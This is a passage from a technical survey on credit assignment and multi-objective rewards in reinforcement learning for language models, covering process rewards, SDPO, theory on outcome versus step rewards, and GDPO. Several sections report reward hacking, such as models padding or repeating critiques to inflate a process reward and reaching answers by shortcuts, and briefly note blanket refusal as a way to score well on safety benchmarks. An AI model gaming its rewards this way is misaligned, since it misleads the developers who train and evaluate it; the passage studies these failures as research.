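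VinePPO, a related method, keeps the verifier's score for the final answer as the reward but replaces PPO's value model with sampled continuations. The current policy finishes the solution several times from the start of each step, and the share of correct answers serves as the value at that point. Because no learned model judges the steps, the policy has nothing new to exploit. However, the method needs more computation. Sampling nine continuations at each of ten steps means generating 90 extra endings for one solution.

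Liu and colleagues also describe StepWiser, a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging a step. It is trained by reinforcement learning on labels based on how much each step changes the success rate. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes an approach that takes less compute, which uses the language model's own probabilities to measure how much each step raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. This needs no continuations, but a model can be confident in a wrong line of reasoning.

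### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, the method that Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, takes its step rewards from the log ratio between two language models, as RTO does. The difference is in the training data. RTO's ratio comes from comparisons of answers, and PRIME's comes from whether the final answer was right. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a standard loss for such a model is

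$$L = -\big[c \log \sigma(R_\phi) + (1 - c)\log(1 - \sigma(R_\phi))\big]$$

where $R_\phi$ is the sum of the token log ratios, times $\beta$, as in DPO. The reward for a step is the part of the sum that falls on its tokens. If three steps contribute +0.8, −2.0 and +0.2, the total is −1.0, so the model gives the solution a 27% chance of being right and puts the blame on the second step.

PRIME partly addresses each of DeepSeek's objections. It assigns rewards to tokens, so nobody has to define or label steps. The reward model can also keep learning during reinforcement learning from the policy's latest answers and the verifier's verdicts on them, which makes it harder for the policy to find and keep exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

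However, as with all rewards learned from finished answers, the labels determine only the total reward. The verifier did not check whether the solution went wrong at the second step.

### Process rewards in 2026

Reward hacking remains a problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is a reward model that writes critiques of answers, and its process reward measures how well those critiques match critiques by people. An early version of the process reward was based on how many of the people's points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. A second version also accounted for superfluous critiques. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for the right verdict fell. The researchers then had the scoring model check for repetition first. Gao and colleagues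 saw the same kind of padding on a different task.

In a survey of work up to 2026, Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome models for choosing among solutions and guiding a search, as long as reliable step scores are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. They suggest that a shortage of step labels may make the rewards noisy enough to hack. They also warn that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. This is a particular problem in training because the way the policy writes changes constantly.

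Developers have found ways to use step scores without letting the policy exploit them. Some use a process reward model to prepare a fixed set of training data. One method in Liu and colleagues' survey, BCPG-NSA, looks for correct steps inside failed solutions, so that training doesn't have to penalize a step like "3 × 12 = 36" for a later mistake. Another, CSO, is for agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. CSO uses the process reward model only to pick out a candidate for the critical step in a failed attempt. It then tries an alternative step, lets the agent continue, and trains on the alternative only if the attempt now succeeds.

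Rewarding only the final answer also has a drawback, which sustains interest in judging the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to difficult science questions through shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits, when the question calls for a derivation. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards both methods equally. The researchers conjecture that training with such rewards encourages shortcuts, and suggest that developers penalize flawed methods as well as wrong answers. They don't claim to have shown the cause, and propose a controlled training experiment as the next step.

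## Does finer credit make learning easier?

The experiments so far do not fit a simple story. Token rewards raised win rates in chat, while step scores added little in mathematics and sometimes did great harm. The usual argument for finer credit is that scoring the parts of an answer should speed up learning. The argument needs four premises:

- A policy needs more samples to learn from a single score.
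- The benefit comes from placing credit more finely, and not from extra information that the fine scores happen to carry.
- The fine scores are accurate enough to use.
- Finer rewards leave less room for gaming.

### How many samples a single score needs

Zhong and colleagues, who developed RTO, support their method with a proposition about search. A learner wants to find the best answer of $H$ tokens, with $A$ possible tokens at each position. A strong language model $\pi^*$ supplies the scores. An answer's score is the log of its probability under $\pi^*$, and a token's reward is the log of that token's probability. The number of answers the learner has to try is

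$$A^H \ \text{with whole-answer scores}, \qquad A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)} \ \text{with token rewards}$$

The number $\xi$ describes how strongly $\pi^*$ favours its best answer, which must have a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. With ten possible tokens ($A = 10$), five positions and $\xi = 1$, that probability is at least 0.1, and the formulas give 100,000 tries with whole-answer scores and 100 with token rewards.

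The saving comes from pruning. Suppose the first two tokens of an attempt have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Their joint probability is 0.06, and further tokens can only lower it, so the learner can rule out all 1,000 answers that begin with those two tokens.

The second formula leaves out a factor of up to $H$. If one answer has a probability of 1, then $\xi = 0$ and the formula gives ten tries. But the problem is then like a five-digit combination lock that shows the first wrong digit, which can take nine wrong tries for each digit plus the final correct one, or 46 in all. Correcting for this raises the 100 in the example to at most 500, still far below 100,000.

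More seriously, the proposition assumes that a learner with whole-answer scores can infer nothing about one answer from another, whereas a neural network generalises. Pruning also works only because the log of a probability is never positive. If later tokens could earn positive rewards, a poor opening might still lead to the best answer. And if every token except the last earned zero, token rewards would be no more useful than a single score.

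### When totals are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved what looks like the opposite result. They found that learning from total scores is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ recorded attempts, each with only a total score. It fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, uses the model to fill in the missing rewards, and then runs any algorithm that needs step rewards. The resulting error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

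$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is now the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C(\pi)$ measures coverage. For each choice in each state, it compares how often $\pi$ makes that choice with how often the recorded data contain it, and takes the largest ratio.

Covering single choices can be much easier than covering whole sequences. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, and the state is just the step number. If the choices in the recorded attempts were random, each option appears in about half of the attempts, so $C$ is at most 2, but any particular sequence of ten choices appears in only about one in 1,024.

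If one step is rated too high and another too low, the errors can cancel in the total. But when many routes pass through the same state, the data combine different routes into it with different routes out. For the total to be right in every combination, all the routes in must have the same error, and all the routes out must have the opposite one. Such an error is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

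Text lacks this structure. The state contains everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token generation, covering single choices is essentially the same as covering whole answers. If the recorded answers were random strings of five tokens from a vocabulary of ten, a policy that always wrote the best string would have a $C$ of 100,000. The two theorems are therefore compatible. They also differ in that Zhong and colleagues' learner can choose each attempt in light of the last one, while Jia and colleagues' learner can generalise from one attempt to another.

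Language models don't start from random strings, though. If the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time, a policy that wrote only the successful answers, in the same proportions, would give each of them five times its old probability, so $C$ would be 5 however long the answers were. If the starting model succeeded once in a million attempts, $C$ would be a million. This suggests that the starting model's success rate matters more than the length of its answers.

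### What "polynomial" can hide

A polynomial factor can still be large. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the number of attempts needed grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for a 20-step solution. Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. If the total reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in Jia and colleagues' setting, $H^4$ becomes $H^2$, or 400 for 20 steps.

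Learning from total scores is harder than learning from step rewards by an additional factor of $H$. The hard cases in Ren and Xie's proof have two actions, good coverage and deterministic transitions, so the added difficulty must come from combining many rewards into one number.

These results assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also studied tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. They proved that a learner given only the outcomes of recorded attempts may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts for a task with $H$ steps, even if the data covers individual choices well. Choosing randomly between two options at each of 20 steps gets everything right in about one attempt in a million, so nearly all the outcome labels are zeros. Step labels would reveal the right options after a few attempts. A mathematical solution that fails after any uncorrected mistake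 is closer to this case than to a sum. But a policy that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time still succeeds in 12% of its attempts, so the problem is much less severe with a capable starting model.

Letting the learner choose its own attempts doesn't remove the gap. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a learner can learn from outcome scores alone under a similar coverage condition. They also constructed two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed with outcome scores grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward, but only with $d^2$ when each step is rewarded. Since these problems have only two steps, the difficulty comes from the complexity of the reward.

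*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) compared final-answer labels with step labels in a related task, training real models to verify mathematical solutions. To reach an error of 15% on the MATH benchmark, training with final-answer labels took 4.8 times as many examples. Guo also derives a theoretical ratio of $n/\log n$ for solutions of $n$ steps, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps. The measurement is better evidence, because the two error bounds used in the derivation both grow in proportion to $n$ and so don't produce that ratio. The solutions in the experiment averaged 14.3 steps, so labelling every step took about 14 labels per example, compared with one for a final answer. If every label cost the same, final-answer labels would have been the cheaper way to train the verifier.

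### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

A model can even learn to judge steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a method called TIPS to train a language model to check other models' solutions. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them, and writes a verdict on each step and one on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives every token in its output the same advantage, including the tokens in the unchecked step verdicts.

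The table shows results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines the model's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones.

| Model | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
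| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |

ImplicitPRM, like PRIME, takes its step scores from the log ratio of two language models' probabilities. It was far worse than TIPS at locating errors, even with the same labels and starting model, probably because TIPS lets the model reason in words before judging. The model could find many errors before training, so the outcome rewards seem to have strengthened an existing skill. The comparison with human labels is less informative because the models differ.

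Fan and colleagues explain the effect with information theory. Let $Y$ be the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $Z$ the model's written reasoning, $R$ what the model can represent before reasoning, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. They prove that

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information about the steps that the reasoning adds. On the right, the $H$ terms measure uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before reasoning, the model judges the outcome correctly 90% of the time after reasoning, and the step labels fully determine it. The reasoning must then carry at least $1 - 0.47 - 0$, or 0.53 bits about the steps. That is not much, since identifying the first error in a ten-step solution can take over three bits. The theorem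 shows that the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but not that the printed step verdicts are right.

The formula also suggests that the method should fail when the model guesses outcomes from superficial cues, when training doesn't make its verdicts more accurate, or when success depends only loosely on the steps. A weak model may also be unable to put its checks into words. Tests on agents, where individual actions often matter less to the outcome, fit this account. TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics.

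### Placement or information

Zhong and colleagues kept the total reward fixed in their experiments, and their results suggest that the gains came from where the reward was placed. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found that placement and extra information both matter.

Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses feedback that a pass-or-fail score discards:

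1. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message, a list of failed tests, or a successful attempt at the same problem.
2. The same model rereads the answer with the feedback in its prompt, and computes how likely it would now be to write each token. It generates no new text, so this step is cheap.
3. The change in its predictions becomes the credit. For any candidate token $v$ at position $t$,

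$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the prompt asked for a Python function returning the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was that the list should not include $n$. Suppose that when the model rereads its answer with this feedback, the probability of the plus sign falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the probability of a closing bracket in its place rises from 0.05 to 0.8. The plus sign then gets a credit of −2.2 and the bracket gets +2.8. The model therefore learns both what it got wrong and what it should have written, even though it never wrote the bracket there.

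Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. They then made SDPO's credit coarser while keeping the feedback. Credit for each of the 100 most likely candidate tokens at every position worked best, followed by credit for one token per position, and then by a single averaged number for the whole answer. Finer placement of credit therefore helped, but the feedback also helped without it, since even the single number beat GRPO.

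Changing the feedback while keeping the credit equally fine also had a large effect. After 60 training steps, error output alone gave 39.9%, a successful attempt alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%.

On science questions and tool use, the environment returned only pass or fail, so SDPO used the policy's own successful attempts as feedback on its failures. These tasks come closer to a test of credit placement, because GRPO had the same kinds of attempts and scores. Hübotter and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO across five subjects and two models. Nearly all of the gain came from chemistry, where SDPO led by 6.4 points with one model and 23.3 with the other. Across the other eight comparisons, SDPO averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average, perhaps because GRPO rewards the filler in a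 successful answer as much as the useful steps.

Another complication in comparing SDPO with GRPO is that GRPO also adjusts how much the policy learns from each question, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*. If a share $p$ of the attempts at a question succeed, the total size of GRPO's advantages is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. SDPO's credit stays about the same size whatever the success rate. When Liu and colleagues multiplied SDPO's loss for each question by this factor, average accuracy over five tasks rose by 3.2 points with Qwen3-8B and 1.8 with OLMo-3-7B. Evidently, how much weight each question gets still matters even when credit is divided well within an answer.

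### Noise and bias

An estimate of a token's credit can have variance, which is random error that averages out over many samples, and bias, which is error in a consistent direction that more samples don't remove. GRPO's basic advantage, without the division by the standard deviation, has almost no bias but a lot of variance, because most tokens get credit for results they didn't affect. A fine-grained score from a model usually has less variance, but the model's mistakes bias it.

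Suppose a single-score estimate of a token's credit has a random error of 0.5 per sample and no bias, while a fine score has a random error of 0.1 and a bias of 0.05. The typical error of the average is then:

| Samples | Single score | Fine score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The fine score is better up to about 96 samples and worse after that, so a biased source of credit is most useful when samples are scarce. The bias can do more damage in real training, because the policy learns to exploit it.

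The quality of SDPO's credit depends on how well the model can use feedback. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because such a small model is poor at finding its own mistakes. Hübotter and colleagues also tried combining the two methods' advantages, weighting GRPO's at 90% and SDPO's at 10%. The combination clearly beat SDPO alone with Qwen3-0.6B but did slightly worse with Qwen3-8B. GRPO's unbiased but noisy score helps less as the model's own judgement improves.

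Letting the source of credit change freely with the policy was also risky. When the latest version of the policy always reread the answers to assign credit, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen copy of the starting model and about 50% with a copy that changed slowly.

In *OPPO*, Li and colleagues address a different source of bias, which is that SDPO judges each token without regard to how the answer is going. They put the correct answer in the prompt, measure how much this multiplies the probability of each token, and call the ratio $\lambda_t$. They then treat $\lambda_t$ as evidence about whether the attempt will succeed, and update the estimated chance of success $V_t$ by Bayes' rule:

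$$\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{V_{t-1}}{1-V_{t-1}} + \log\lambda_t$$

A token's advantage is the change in $V$. A token with a ratio of 3 triples the odds of success, which raises a 50% chance to 75%, an advantage of +0.25. The same ratio raises a 2% chance to only about 6%, an advantage of +0.04. Credit therefore concentrates on tokens written while the outcome is still uncertain.

The method improved on GRPO, SDPO and another baseline by up to 6.0 points on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition and 5.2 on AIME 2024. Bayes' rule requires the token's probability in attempts that will fail, but Li and colleagues approximate this with its ordinary probability. By their analysis, the approximation is least accurate when the chance of success is near 50%, which is also when tokens get the most weight. The errors accumulate over longer answers, although the gains over the other methods also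 grew with length. As a safeguard, the verifier's verdict determines the sign of every token's advantage and the finer estimates affect only its size, so a correct step in a failed answer still can't receive positive credit.

Rewarding each step can favor a worse answer even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Some developers reward each step with the average final score the policy would earn from that point. Suppose a safe first step always leads to a final score of 0.9. A bolder first step leads to a score of 1 if the next step is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the policy gets that next step right half the time. Over two steps, the safe route earns a total reward of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The bold route, when completed correctly, earns only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, although its answer is better.

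Rewarding the change in the average score fixes this. If the starting average is 0.7, the safe route earns 0.2 and the bold one 0.3. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding these changes, called advantages, leads to the best policy whichever policy is used to calculate them, while rewarding the averages themselves can lead to a worse one. Their guarantee weakens as solutions get longer, because small errors in each step's credit can add up.

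### Less room for gaming

Finer rewards could in principle discourage a policy from reaching right answers by bad means, because the bad steps would lose credit. This can work only if the finer scores change the total reward, since redistributing the same total leaves the training goal unchanged. But scores that change the total also give the policy more to exploit, as when Gao and colleagues' model padded its solutions with trivial steps.

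There is little direct evidence. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that giving credit for each test passed made no clear difference to reward hacking in a coding environment. However, each program still received a single overall score, so the reward was graded rather than dense, and the result doesn't show whether scoring parts of the program would help.

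## Rewarding several criteria at once

The methods described so far mostly divide credit for one overall quality among the parts of an answer. Multi-objective rewards instead score several qualities separately, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) treats how many criteria to use and how finely to judge an answer as separate design choices.

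### Weighted sums and their limits

With $K$ criteria, the reward for an answer is a vector, $(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_K(x,y))$. The training algorithm needs one number to multiply each update, so developers usually take a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Scalarization turns several scores into one number. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe fixed weights as the early approach and argue that they can't suit users who want different things.

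Policies can sometimes be compared without weights. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state this definition in terms of losses. There are usually many Pareto-optimal policies, and the weights are one way to choose among them.

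The standard objection to weighted sums is that some Pareto-optimal policies are not the best choice under any weights. Suppose a developer has three policies, whose scores for helpfulness and safety are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest sum.

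However, a language model samples its answers at random, so the developer has more than three options. A policy that behaves like the helpful one half the time and like the safe one the other half scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates the compromise. Mixing policies in different proportions gives average scores anywhere between theirs. With these mixtures available, every Pareto-optimal policy is a best choice for some set of weights, although it may tie with others.

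The mixed policy is balanced only on average, though. Half of its answers are as helpful as possible but completely unsafe. If every answer has to be balanced, the mixture is useless and the objection holds. The developer then needs to combine each answer's scores in some way other than adding them. For example, taking the lower of the two scores gives 0 for every answer from either extreme policy, so the mixed policy also averages 0, while the compromise gets 0.4.

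Ties also make it hard to adjust the balance between criteria gradually by changing their weights. With equal weights, the helpful policy, the safe policy and all their mixtures have the same total, so the drift penalty determines which is best. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the helpful, unsafe answer and the safe, unhelpful one, and $\beta$ is 0.05. With equal weights, the trained policy still writes each half the time. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.55, it writes the helpful answer 88% of the time, and at 0.6, 98% of the time.

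Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the policy they intended from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Weights can also change properties that aren't among the criteria, as Wu, Hu and colleagues found with answer length.

### Updates that help one criterion and hurt another

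Even when a policy could improve on both criteria, a weighted update may make one of them worse. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the direction that most improves quality is (1, 0), and the direction that most improves brevity is (−0.5, 1). With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the update is (−0.2, 0.8), which improves brevity by about 0.9 but reduces quality by 0.2. A slightly larger step of (0.2, 1) would improve brevity by the same amount and also improve quality by 0.2.

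Chen and colleagues designed a method called RACO to find such steps. It starts from the weighted update and adds a correction that raises the smallest improvement on any criterion. In early versions the correction sometimes favoured a criterion that the user had given little weight, so RACO caps each criterion's part in the correction at that criterion's weight. It trains the model on pairs of answers, as DPO does, and needs no reward models.

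RACO was tested on summaries, where quality and brevity often conflict. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs of summaries in the data, people preferred the longer one for quality. When the criteria had unequal weights, two earlier methods generally improved the one with the larger weight at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both.

RACO's convergence theorem shows that any point where the method settles is also one where the ordinary weighted loss is flat. The correction therefore adds no new kind of end point. Its benefit must come from the path training takes, either because that path leads to a better one of several end points or because training stops before reaching any.

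### Floors, steerable models and portfolios

Developers who can't put a weight on safety may still be able to say how much of it they need. They can maximise one criterion and put a floor under another:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r_1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_2] \ge b$$

In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) applies this approach to language models with an algorithm called MOPO. The usual technique trains on $r_1 + \lambda r_2$ and raises $\lambda$ whenever the policy falls below the floor. This is still a weighted sum, but the weight is set during training. Agnihotri notes that such methods often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate.

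A floor on an average score also allows many individual answers to score badly, as mixtures do. In the three-policy example, a policy that writes the helpful, unsafe answer 70% of the time averages 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. It meets a safety floor of 0.3 even though most of its answers score zero for safety.

Another approach is to train one model that takes the weights as an input, so that users can change the balance later. Xu and colleagues use a small network to generate the weights from each prompt. A further layer converts these weights into an adjustment to the policy's internal state just before it predicts a token. The balance can then differ between, say, a medical question and a request for a joke. They train the small network partly on targets derived from the reward models' scores, so that the criterion on which an answer scored highest gets the largest weight.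 These targets reflect the answer's strengths, which may differ from what the user needed.

Merging lets developers change the balance between criteria without retraining. They train a separate model for each criterion and take a weighted average of the models' parameters, $\theta = \sum_k w_k \theta_k$. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a merged model with a single model trained with DPO on the mixed data. The merged model gave harmless answers 60.4% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 67.3%, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for the DPO model. The merged model was therefore safer but less helpful, and the average of the two scores was almost the same for both models.

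Kim and colleagues instead propose keeping a small portfolio of policies. A policy that is best for one set of weights is often nearly best for similar ones, so a few policies may cover every possibility. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the weighted reward of policy $\pi$, minus any drift penalty. A portfolio is good enough if, for every set of weights $w$, it contains a policy with

$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{\pi'} J_w(\pi') - \delta$$

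where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the permitted losses. Among the three policies in the earlier example, the helpful one is best whenever $w$ is at least 0.5, and the safe one is best otherwise. A portfolio of those two loses nothing under any weights. It also leaves out the compromise, because the definition of a good portfolio uses weighted sums.

Their algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the possible weights and trains a new policy only where it can't prove that an existing one is good enough. It then removes redundant policies. For $d$ criteria and precision settings $\mu$ and $\alpha$, the portfolio has at most

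$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies. With two criteria, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this comes to 557, and with three it is over 230,000, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a small portfolio. The practical case depends on the experiments, in which PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best achievable reward than equally large portfolios built from random or evenly spaced weights.

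### Whether helpfulness and safety must conflict

Huang and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from the training prompts. Safety datasets consist largely of harmful requests, for which a short refusal is a safe answer, while helpfulness datasets consist largely of harmless requests. When the researchers sampled answers to safety prompts, over 30% got the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 didn't raise the best scores.

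As expected, training on only one kind of data improved one criterion and worsened the other. The starting model, a version of Llama 3, gave harmless responses 46.7% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 50%. Training on safety data alone raised harmlessness to 90.4% but lowered the win rate to 35.9%, while training on helpfulness data alone lowered harmlessness to 30.0% and raised the win rate to 68.3%.

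The MORA method rewrites the prompts. A language model takes safety prompts that the policy answers unhelpfully and merges each with a helpfulness prompt. A question about breaking into a house might become a question about which weaknesses burglars look for and how a homeowner can fix them. The policy then answers each new prompt several times. MORA keeps the prompts that produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers, and trains on the pairs of answers with the widest gap in reward. In the main experiments, 5,856 of these examples replaced the safety-only data.

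The next table compares methods that trained on helpfulness and safety together.

| Method | Harmless (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| MO-ODPO (adds a constraint) | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| RSDPO-W (selects better answer pairs) | 94.0 | 70.1 |
| MORA (rewrites prompts) | 96.5 | 79.1 |

MO-ODPO and RSDPO-W reached about 95% harmlessness without new prompts and with almost no loss of helpfulness compared with ordinary DPO. Results from the ordinary mixture therefore overstate how much helpfulness a model must lose to become safer. Only MORA added a further nine or ten points of helpfulness. This gain fits the claim about one-sided prompts, but MORA also changed how answer pairs were chosen, so the rewriting may not explain all of it.

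The tests also make harmony between helpfulness and harmlessness easier to achieve. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, measured harmlessness, while AlpacaEval, which contains mostly ordinary requests, measured helpfulness. No single request required a trade-off between the two. A model could therefore get full marks on both by learning to tell the two kinds of request apart, then refusing everything in AdvBench and helping with everything in AlpacaEval.

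Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict when a user asks for something harmful, such as instructions for making a bomb, an example Chen and colleagues give. They scored both criteria on the same sensitive prompts from the BeaverTails benchmark, and RACO generally achieved better combinations of the two than the two earlier methods. When harmlessness had most of the weight, however, RACO was slightly less harmless than those methods and much more helpful. Better training can therefore avoid unnecessary losses, but some trade-offs between the two criteria remain.

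### Checklists for individual prompts

Broad criteria such as helpfulness mean different things for different requests. A checklist, or rubric, replaces them with requirements that a person or a language model writes for each prompt. A judge, usually another language model, marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met.

Suppose the prompt asks for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon. The checklist might require the notice to name the day, give the hours, suggest storing some water, be polite and stay under 80 words. Each item is much easier to judge than overall quality, and a failed item shows what was wrong with the notice.

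With equal weights, however, a notice that omits the day scores 0.8, and so does one that runs to 90 words, though only the second is useful to the tenants. The developer could give the day a larger weight, or count the other items only if the day is right. A checklist also ignores any merit or fault that its author didn't think of, and a policy may learn to satisfy the wording of an item without serving its purpose.

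GRPO suits checklists because it compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so scores from different checklists don't have to share a scale. But an item that all or none of the answers meet has no effect on the comparison, and items become easier at different rates as the policy improves. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention Focal Reward, a method that addresses this by estimating how close each rubric criterion is to being fully met.

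### How GRPO loses the difference between criteria

Developers usually add several rewards together and give GRPO the total. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (January 2026) point out that GRPO then discards information when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail criteria. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and each total is 0.5 away from it. The sample standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues use, is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same and the answer that meets both criteria gets no more credit than the one that met only one. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the totals, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*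 (2026) also notes.

GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results afterwards. For answer $j$ in a group of $G$,

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}\big(r_k^{(1)}, \dots, r_k^{(G)}\big)}{\text{std}\big(r_k^{(1)}, \dots, r_k^{(G)}\big)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

The last step normalises $A^{(j)}$ over the whole batch of prompts so that the updates don't grow with the number of criteria. The table leaves this step out and gives both criteria a weight of 1.

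| Criteria met by each answer | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither; one | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither; both | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Only the first; only the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

As the last row shows, GDPO can still lose information. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with three answers, of which two meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, contrary to what they write, because each answer's two separate advantages are non-zero but exact opposites, so they cancel in the sum.

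Leaving out the division is a simpler way to distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, since the advantages are then ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, but the model's outputs had the correct format 0% of the time. A likely reason is that the reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for format only from 0 to 1, so differences in format had little influence on the total. Normalising each reward separately also fixes this difference in scale, which may matter more in practice than the ties.

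With GDPO, the same model had an average accuracy of 32.8% on the tool-calling benchmark and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less with the change from GRPO to GDPO, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in format. All figures are averages over five training runs.

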